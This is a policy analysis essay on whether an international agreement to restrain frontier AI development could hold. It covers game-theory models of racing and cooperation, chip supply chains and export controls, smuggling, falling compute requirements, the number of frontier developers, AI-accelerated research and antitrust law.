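Real decisions would not be independent. A cheaper training method or a war could tempt every actor at once, so breaches would tend to happen together. In the extreme case, either all ten actors comply or all ten cheat, and the chance of full compliance stays at 95%. If instead each actor is most tempted when all the others are holding back, breaches will tend to happen one at a time, and the chance of full compliance could fall as low as 50%. Each actor's 95% chance of complying could also change with the size of the group, for instance if members find it harder to watch nine others than one.

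The calculation also leaves out time. If 95% is each actor's chance of complying for one year, and years are independent too, ten actors have an 8% chance of going five years without a breach.

Differences between the actors make the problem worse. In a weakest-link problem, nobody gains by providing more than the least willing actor does. The developer or state least worried about AI would therefore set the level of restraint for everyone. Caparrós and Finus argue that the others may have to pay that actor to do more.

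Payments can also cause trouble. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 by cooperating and decide by majority how to share it. They might start with 100 each, but two of them could then agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. A majority could overturn any other division in the same way.

Two pieces of evidence are more encouraging. Countries eradicated smallpox, which required success everywhere, although a similar effort has not yet eradicated polio. In some experiments, groups reached the best outcome once players could exclude others from the shared good. Nobody can exclude a country from the effects of an AI disaster, so the nearest equivalent would be to deny outsiders the means to reach the frontier of AI.

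AI restraint is also not a pure weakest-link good, because outsiders need time to catch up and the members' restraint can slow them down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has fewer ideas left to absorb as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to draw level. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an incomplete agreement could give members time for safety work, even if it could not keep them safe indefinitely. The weakest-link problem becomes serious once the agreement has to last longer than outsiders need to catch up.

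### Could self-interest be enough?

So far, restraint has been a sacrifice that each country would like others to make. Several recent papers argue that a state might want to hold back for its own sake, because an AI system that nobody controls would also destroy the country that built it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, direct this argument at people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. These people assume it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, rivals might go to war to stop the project, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

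They conclude that the two superpowers face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back. It should do so if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

A state needs more trust in each rival when there are several and any one of them can spoil the outcome by racing. With the same payoffs, and if rivals decide independently, it would need to be 58% sure that each of four rivals won't race, or 78% sure for each of nine.

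Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state races despite the danger. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results the United States considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. Adding rivals makes this situation more likely. If each rival had only a 5% chance of going ahead, two rivals would create a combined risk of just under 10%, and the United States would hold back. A third would raise the risk to 14%, and the United States would race.

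Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider two powers that already have an agreement, which they verify using special mechanisms on AI chips. If one power cheats and the other notices, both race. Cheating does not pay as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1,

where W is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins. Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for W and 0.1 for d. A power would then cheat only if its chance of winning was above 74%, and they think that quick detection could keep it below that. The result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating attractive.

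A third model, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asks how costly a loss of control must be before two self-interested states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe in return for a better chance of finishing first. The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of a safe win. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, the model's formulas give three results:

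- If C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser can share some of the benefits, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

A state that is far behind can be harder to persuade. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice. In the model, the leader then pauses regardless, but the laggard races unless C is at least 3.9, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. So the laggard may hold out even when self-interest restrains the leader.

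A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. Like the other two models, this one has only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent, but they expect that a moratorium would be rational less often with more players.

Gan also models only two countries, and is less optimistic about how long their shared interest lasts. Both gain from a mutual pause, but each would gain more by secretly advancing, so they have to pay for monitoring. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats by switching them to research can reach the frozen frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring needed to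 deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain a pause at all. Closer rivals have less time to react, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12.

These papers give good reasons to doubt that racing is always in a state's interest, but they are much less informative about a world with five or ten frontier actors. Fear of disaster restrains a state only if holding back makes disaster less likely, and holding back reduces the risk less with each additional rival that might go ahead anyway.

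### Penalties for staying out

Members can also penalize countries that stay out. In the ten-country example, the penalty must be at least 1.5 to hold a coalition of four together, 4 for a coalition of five, and 31.5 for all ten. The necessary penalty grows quickly because, as the coalition grows, each member has to do more and each outsider benefits more.

Nordhaus proposes a "climate club" based on this idea. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions. To get other countries to join, they charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outside the club, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods.

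He tested the proposal in an economic model that divides the world into 15 regions, with tariffs from 0% to 10%:

- Without a tariff, no region joins at any carbon price.
- At a carbon price of $25 per ton and a tariff of 1%, six regions stay out.
- At $50 and 6%, two regions stay out.
- At $100, some regions stay out even if the tariff is 10%.

One of his calculations shows how this works for the United States. If the other high-income countries are members and the carbon price is $25, joining costs the United States a net $8.2 billion a year without a tariff. With a 4% tariff, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

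Clubs that ask for too much can achieve less. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50, because so few regions accept the higher target. A restraint agreement that demanded a complete halt might similarly attract fewer members than one that demanded pacing, unless it imposed heavier penalties.

Nordhaus's results may not carry over to AI. His tariffs are small enough to benefit the countries that impose them, and he assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Refusing to sell chips to an outsider costs the seller money. A state that expects AI to decide the balance of power may also accept losses much larger than a few percent of its trade. An AI agreement might fail if it left out even two capable developers, although a climate club with 13 of 15 regions would be a great success.

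A fee for leaving could complement penalties for never joining. In an example by Grabisch and colleagues, charging countries that withdraw can produce a larger stable coalition.

### What a minimum participation clause does

A minimum participation clause changes what a country gets by refusing to join. Suppose the ten countries write a treaty that takes effect only if all of them sign. If one refuses, the treaty fails and everyone gets 9.5, whereas without the clause the country that stayed out would get 81.5 while the other nine restrained themselves. Each country therefore prefers to sign and get 50. Grabisch and colleagues describe a branch of theory, developed by Chander and Tulkens, that supports full cooperation in the same way, by assuming that the whole coalition dissolves if any member leaves.

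A lower threshold can also work. If the treaty needs eight members, each of the eight gets 34, which is much better than 9.5, and none of them can leave without ending the treaty. But the two outsiders get 65.5 each, so every country would like to be an outsider, and the negotiations may stall while they all wait for others to sign.

Members may also not want to enforce the clause. If nine countries have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would get 41.5 each by going ahead without the tenth and only 9.5 each by giving up, so they would gain by rewriting the clause. The tenth country can foresee this and may refuse because of it.

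This threat should be more believable for AI, to the extent that AI restraint is a weakest-link good. If one capable outsider would make everyone else's restraint pointless, the members gain nothing by going ahead without it, and the outsider knows they won't. A clause that names every capable actor also protects early signers, who give up nothing until every named actor has joined.

But the clause gives every actor on the list a veto. A state that cares less about AI risk than the others could demand payment for its signature or let the treaty fail. This becomes more likely as the number of capable actors grows. Members would also have to decide who counts as capable when they write the clause, so a company founded a year later would not be on the list.

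## How far does control of chips limit the number of frontier actors?

An agreement that has to include every capable actor is easier to reach when there are few of them. There are still few partly because only a handful of firms, nearly all based in the United States and its partners, can make advanced AI chips. If those countries refuse to sell the chips, most other states can't reach the frontier on their own. China probably still can, though with fewer projects than it would otherwise have. Control of chips also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires.

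### From design to data centre

MIRI, a nonprofit whose governance team has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that nobody outside the existing supply chain could easily replicate it. The main steps are:

1. A company designs the processor. American firms design most AI chips, and Nvidia alone has 80–90% of the market, according to the wiki page EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*.
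2. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the processor on a silicon wafer. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes over 90% of advanced AI chips, according to *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous web page whose figures are best read as approximate.
3. To print the smallest transistors, the foundry needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.
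4. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The same web page gives SK Hynix about 57–62% of this market and Samsung about 22%. Both are South Korean. Most of the remaining fifth or so belongs to the American firm Micron.
5. TSMC joins processors and memory into a single package.
6. Cloud companies and AI developers install the finished chips in data centres.

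Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, identifies the wafers, the packaging and the memory as the three main bottlenecks in production.

Design is a weaker chokepoint than Nvidia's market share suggests, because large customers can design their own chips. Google's are called TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. But new designers mostly use the same foundry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan.

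### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of its compute, about 18%, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

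Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government could therefore regulate most of this compute through five American companies.

Few other states have large stocks of AI chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major publicly known concentration of them in Australia, Italy or South Korea. In a database of notable models analysed in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

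### Fewer suppliers than in the nuclear trade

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states, restricts exports of goods a country could use to build a bomb. Each dual-use good on its list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

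An embargo on a product works only if all its suppliers take part. If each supplier is independently 95% likely to take part, the embargo has an 86% chance of holding with three suppliers, 74% with six and 5% with 59.

A chip has to pass through every step of production, so an embargo on chips can succeed even if it holds at only one step. A country that found someone to design and make its processors would still need memory.

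Controlling chips would mainly require the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cooperate. If they agree, they can put pressure on every state that can't make its own chips, whether or not that state has signed anything. Belfield adds that frontier training needs huge and visible infrastructure, so international rules could focus on five to ten very large companies. He also says this argument would be undermined if ever larger training runs stopped bringing gains, algorithms improved greatly, or developers found ways to spread training across many small sites.

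China can retaliate against chip controls by withholding supplies that the United States needs. It has about 90% of the rare earths that semiconductor manufacturing requires, and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. China has already cut off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said resuming some Nvidia sales to China was necessary to restart them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Denying chips to a small holdout may therefore be much easier than denying them to China.

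### What China can make for itself

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and to the equipment for making them, since October 2022. China's leading designer of AI chips is Huawei, and its leading foundry is SMIC. In a detailed study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI made these median estimates:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
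| Their computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Computing power produced in 2028, in H100s | about 1 million, with Chinese-made HBM only | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's and less than half of what Broadcom shipped to Google in a single quarter.

The quality gap comes mostly from lithography. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print each layer in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. The process it currently uses for mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

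The quantity gap comes mostly from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out in 2026. Chinese production of HBM is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are also improving, and its advantage in compute per unit of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's advantage in total compute will fall only from about 200 times to 100 times, assuming Huawei uses no foreign or slower memory.

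Huawei would still trail Nvidia even after a very large expansion. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China, expecting it to become self-sufficient in AI processors by 2027 or 2028 and in the next generation of HBM by 2028. Huawei can also partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard unit has 72. How well such large systems work depends on software, where Huawei is years behind. Its engineers tried to help the Chinese company DeepSeek train a model on Huawei chips, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

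If the members of a restraint agreement halt, though, China only has to reach the level at which they stopped, rather than match a growing supply of chips. The ratio between Huawei and Nvidia may therefore be the wrong measure in that case.

By a rough calculation, a third of Huawei's 2026 chip output would complete a frontier training run that year in about four months. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Belfield thought a run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030, and steady growth on that path would put a frontier run in 2026 at about 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the calculation assumes that it averages a third of this during training.

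This leaves out the software problems and the compute a developer needs for experiments and for serving users. But it suggests that chip controls limit China to perhaps one or two frontier projects at once, and don't keep the country as a whole below a fixed level. The controls are more effective if the members are pacing, because an outsider with a few percent of the members' chip supply will struggle to keep up.

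### Do export controls speed up China's own industry?

A common objection to export controls is that they help create the Chinese chip industry they are supposed to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. If this is right, the controls give the governments that impose them more power now to limit who can build frontier AI, but those governments will lose that power sooner.

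Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports. Epoch AI's study of Huawei describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers run more of their work on Huawei chips and find faults in its software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers switch.

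Anthropic's *2028* (2026) replies that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. China's main subsidy programmes for chips began years before the export controls. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with Chinese developers and gains from controls on them.

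In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, which McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export there. This provided a partial test of whether demand for Huawei chips came only from the lack of an alternative, in which case Chinese companies should have been free to switch back. But Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

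The Chinese government therefore seems willing to give up a lot of compute to protect its domestic industry. This supports Anthropic's claim that selling chips to China would not stop it from building its own. It also means the promise of chips may be a weak incentive for China to join an agreement. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but they don't fully control which chips they buy.

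The objection is stronger for finished chips than for the machines that make them. Selling fewer chips to China gives Huawei more customers, but more customers don't make up for a lack of EUV machines. Restrictions on manufacturing equipment may therefore last longer than restrictions on chips. Once China has a complete supply chain, it could sell chips to other countries, and any embargo on a third state would then need China's cooperation.

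### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Chips are small and valuable, and smugglers have moved many of them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI compute. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

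China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers chip smuggling a plausible explanation for the difference. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

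A single developer with all 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete the 10²⁷-operation run from the earlier example in under two months. Controls this leaky would therefore not reliably keep out a rich state with no chip industry. An agreement that included China would be harder to evade, because China is the largest destination for smuggled chips and would then be helping to look for them.

A company can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was generally legal because US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Epoch AI leaves rented compute out of its smuggling estimate, so China has access to more foreign chips than that figure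 shows.

The US government moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for export controls, said that its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, as BIS (2026) put it in a press release. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how the rule works:

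- Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies to a company whose ultimate parent is based there.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use.
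- Data centres that share work through a network count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

An H100 scores nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at a third of full speed, they would take about 125 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. The rule therefore allows enough chips for ordinary business use but too few for frontier training, unless a developer can combine many data centres undetected.

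The effect of the licence requirement will depend on enforcement, because it applies only when the seller knows what the data centre is for, and a Chinese developer could use a local company to hide its involvement. The US government can also grant licences or change the rule, as it did when it approved the H200. Members of a restraint agreement would need to trust the US government to keep using chip controls for safety, even when it could trade them for something else.

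### Old chips and better algorithms

Even if an embargo worked perfectly from tomorrow, an outsider would keep the chips it already had. MIRI expects this stock to shrink gradually as chips break down and become obsolete.

Chips become obsolete quickly while the frontier keeps growing. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 10% of the world's compute and no new chips would have 3% after one year and 0.3% after three. But old chips perform as many operations as they did when new, so if the members have halted, an outsider's stock loses value only when chips physically fail.

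Meanwhile, each remaining chip can achieve more, because researchers find better ways to train models and a fixed level of capability takes less compute every year. EA Crux Project cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of language model training doubles every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate predates the models that now do part of the research, so the current rate could well be faster.

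At the central rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 65% a year. Around two-thirds of an outsider's chips would have to fail every year to cancel this out.

Consider what it does to a compute cap. Suppose that members forbid any training run above 10²⁶ operations, because they believe that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷. The requirement then falls as follows:

- At the start, a dangerous system needs 10 times the cap.
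- After 8 months, it needs 5 times the cap.
- After 16 months, it needs 2.5 times the cap.
- After about 27 months, a developer can build it without breaking the rule.

To keep the same safety margin, members would have to cut the cap by 65% every year. After three years, the cap would be about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

More actors could reach the frontier as the number of chips required falls. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 350,000 H100s working at a third of full speed, and very few companies have that many. Three years later, the same capability would take about 15,000. Crawford cites a Reuters report that several Chinese internet companies each bought about 10,000 H200s in a few months of 2026.

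Chip controls still affect how quickly an outsider gets there. The table shows how many months an outsider would need to reach a fixed capability that takes ten times as much compute as it can currently use:

| The outsider's chip stock | Efficiency doubles every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Stays the same | 47 | 27 | 17 |
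| Shrinks by 10% a year | 57 | 30 | 18 |

At the central estimate, stopping an outsider's chip stock from doubling every year buys 11 more months.

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under the agreement, which may be too pessimistic. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. An outsider with few chips would run fewer experiments, and would have less to copy if the members stopped publishing. If these limits halved the rate of improvement, 27 months would become 53. MIRI's proposed treaty would also ban some research, and MIRI thinks that a state with little compute would need many years to overcome the members' advantage through algorithms alone.

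That estimate depends on the research staying secret or not happening. If one member's laboratory leaked or published a method, it would help every outsider at once, and nobody could take it back as they could a shipment of chips. MIRI's draft would therefore let the treaty's governing body lower the compute limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the member states' council objected. But a lower limit covers more data centres, and at some point inspectors would have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses as well as the largest AI companies.

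## How many companies are at the frontier, and how fast can another join?

In late 2026, three or four companies, all American, have models within about three months of the best. At least seven companies, including three Chinese ones, are within a year. Three of the seven (xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) did not exist at the start of 2023.

### Counting by lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 37 benchmarks into one score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score by November 2026, at 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index.

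For some time after April 2024, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, so a gap in points can be converted into a lag in months. Developers' lags change a lot over time. The American figures below cover 2024 and 2025 and compare each company with the trend line. The Chinese figures, from Epoch AI, start in 2023 and compare the best Chinese model with the best American one.

| Developer | At its closest | At its furthest |
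|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead of trend | 5.7 months behind |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead of trend | 7.2 months behind |
| xAI | 1 month behind | 11.5 months behind |
| Best Chinese developer | 4 months behind | 14 months behind |

These ranges suggest a rough count for late 2026:

- **Three months:** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus xAI when it has a strong new model.
- **Six months:** the same companies and, some of the time, the best Chinese developer.
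- **Twelve months:** at least seven, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI probably all qualify.

How the lag is measured can also change the count. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure it. Suppose the leaders released a model scoring 140 in January and one scoring 150 in July, and a follower reaches 145 in December. The follower is 11 months behind the January model and five months behind the July model, while a line drawn between the leaders' two scores gives a lag of eight months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, but they can hide a sudden jump by one company.

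Users see smaller differences than the index shows. In March 2026, Stanford HAI reported ratings from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI and Google were less than ten points behind it, OpenAI was 22 behind, Alibaba 54 and DeepSeek 79. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. But Arena measures which answers people like, and a model can write pleasant answers without being able to do AI research.

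### What an entrant has to pay for

The 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations in the earlier example would need 350,000 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.7 billion. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost $10.5 billion, not including buildings. The chips would need around 500 megawatts of power.

A new company also has to pay for experiments, many of which fail. If the experiments use twice as much compute as the final run, the rental bill comes to about $5 billion. The company also needs researchers who have trained large models before, and most of them already work for the leaders.

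Investors have been willing to provide sums like this. Stanford HAI found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. But the leaders can increasingly pay for compute out of revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

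Reaching last year's frontier is much cheaper. If algorithms keep improving at the rate estimated earlier, matching the $1.7 billion run a year later would cost about $600 million.

### xAI caught up and Meta fell back

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July with a team of a dozen, several of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. xAI says it took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 H100s. It brought in gas turbines to avoid waiting for a bigger grid connection. It then doubled the number of chips in about three months.

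xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and the model went to the top of the Arena ratings. Grok 4 followed in July, when xAI was one month behind the ECI trend. The company had therefore gone from nothing to the frontier in two years or a little more.

Few founders could repeat this. Musk could raise billions before xAI had much revenue, and Nvidia was willing to sell him the chips. Frontier training runs have also grown, and 100,000 H100s would need almost a year to complete one of 10²⁷ operations.

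Meta fell back despite having more money and more chips. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company would own 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, although it also needed chips for its social networks and advertising. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta delayed the largest one. In response, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to run a new laboratory, and offered some researchers enormous pay packages. Its capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion. Yet Meta was not among the six companies that Stanford HAI placed in Arena's top tier in March 2026.

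A company therefore needs more than chips and money to reach the frontier, so counting the companies that own enough chips would exaggerate the number of frontier actors. Those companies are still worth watching, because Meta's chips, for example, would let it recover much faster than a new company could start.

### Start-ups founded by former staff

The most successful start-up of this kind is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. It matched the best models about three years later, with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

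Later entrants have had less success. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in 2023, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. Neither was in Arena's top tier in March 2026. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to release no product until it had built superintelligence. Benchmarks can't measure a company that releases nothing, so an agreement that defined its members by their published scores would miss it.

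### Is AI-assisted research widening the lead?

Entry would become much harder if the leading companies' own models were helping them extend their lead. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the best evidence on this. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

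*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

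METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, so this result doesn't establish that Anthropic is pulling ahead. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The field as a whole may have sped up less than Anthropic. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

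Comparing released models also probably understates the distance between a leader and a newcomer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Acceleration also makes a lag in months misleading for a restraint agreement, because the follower's own speed matters more than how recently the leader passed it. Suppose the leader gains 30 points a year, double the old rate, and a follower is 15 points behind. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago. If the leader now halts, a follower still gaining 15 points a year needs 12 months to catch up, while one with equally good AI assistance needs six.

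If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a small lead could become very large. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that naively extrapolating this compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, a company six months behind might never catch up unless the leader slowed down or others obtained its model.

Leading companies' knowledge about AI-assisted research is valuable to followers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Reports by outside evaluators could therefore help followers catch up.

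### Small numbers and antitrust law

Having few companies makes a cartel easier to sustain for the same reasons that it makes restraint easier. The 2023 US merger guidelines measure concentration by summing the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, and call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Four equal firms score 2,500, which is above that threshold, and six score 1,667, which is below it. Regulators therefore already watch for collusion in markets with few enough companies to make restraint practical.

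The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output without weighing their benefits. It is less clear how they would treat a deal to improve products more slowly, but a safety motive might not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said a defence could not rest on the claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

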